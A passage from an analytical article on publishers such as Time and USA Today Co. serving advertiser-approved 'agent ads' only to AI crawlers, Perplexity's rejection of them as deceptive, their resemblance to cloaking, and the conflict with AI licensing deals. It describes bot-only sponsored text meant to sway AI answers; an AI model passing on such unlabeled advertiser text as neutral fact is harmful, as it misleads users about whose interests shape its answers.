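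But a researcher has to know about sponsorship to take it into account, so Pachal's argument is a reason to make sure the label reaches the model, whether or not the user sees it. Agent ads also need a label more than most affiliate articles do, because the advertiser approves every word of an agent ad, while the writer of an affiliate article may have compared several products.

### Perplexity's objection

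Less than two weeks after Digiday reported on Time's ads, Perplexity said it had blocked them from influencing its search index. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that the company also warned publishers that using such ads could lower their trust score in the index. If the score applies to a whole website, an ad could also make Perplexity less likely to cite the publisher's journalism.

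Howard said that Time had shown Perplexity the markdown and HTML versions side by side, and called the ads "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. Goodhart argues that models give better answers when they have current facts that the brand has checked. This is a good argument for facts such as the size of Ally's ATM network, but a poor one for the question of which bank is best, because Ally has an obvious interest in naming itself.

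The ads also resemble cloaking, in which a website shows crawlers different content from what it shows people. Search engines have long penalized the practice. An AI company can detect the difference by fetching a page once as a bot and once as an ordinary browser. Crawlers disguised as browsers would not see the ads, because they get the readers' version. MediaPost's *Cloudflare Points Finger At Perplexity, Accusing Firm Of Stealth Activity* reports that Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using such crawlers when websites block its declared bot.

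Clear labeling also creates a problem for the advertiser. Mobian marks the beginning and end of each ad in the page's code, so an AI company could remove them all with a simple rule. In the interview with Howard, Pachal asked why a model that can separate the ad from the article wouldn't throw the ad away. A publisher could blend the ad into the article to make it harder to filter, but that would make Perplexity's charge of deception much more convincing.

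Some AI companies also have a commercial reason to filter the ads. OpenAI sells its own ads in ChatGPT, separate from the answers, and Digiday reports that 26% of responses contain one. A brand that could get its content into ChatGPT's answers through Time would have less reason to pay OpenAI.

### Ads in pages a licensee has paid for

The conflict is sharper for USA Today Co. than for Time, which admits about 70 AI agents. USA Today Co. admits only bots with an approved relationship, so many of the bots that received its ads could belong to companies that pay for its journalism. Perplexity, which has licenses with both publishers and is one of USA Today Co.'s three announced licensees, has already rejected the kind of ad that Time sells.

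A licensee has good reason to object, because it would be paying for an article and receiving extra text that costs money to process and could bias its answers. It could ask for a lower price or insist on a feed without ads.

Ad income would have to be substantial to justify that risk. At a hypothetical price of $50 per thousand bot visits, USA Today Co. would need 100 million visits to pages with ads to earn $5 million, roughly what AI licenses appear to have brought in during each of the last two reported quarters. Its World Cup coverage drew slightly fewer than 100 million page views.

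USA Today Co. could avoid most of the conflict by keeping advertisers' material out of its news articles. It could publish sponsored articles on their own pages, show them to both readers and bots, and label them as sponsored in the metadata. Licenses could then let AI companies choose whether to receive them. Advertisers would probably reach fewer AI systems, but USA Today Co. would not have to hide anything from its readers or put ads in the reporting that Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity have agreed to license.
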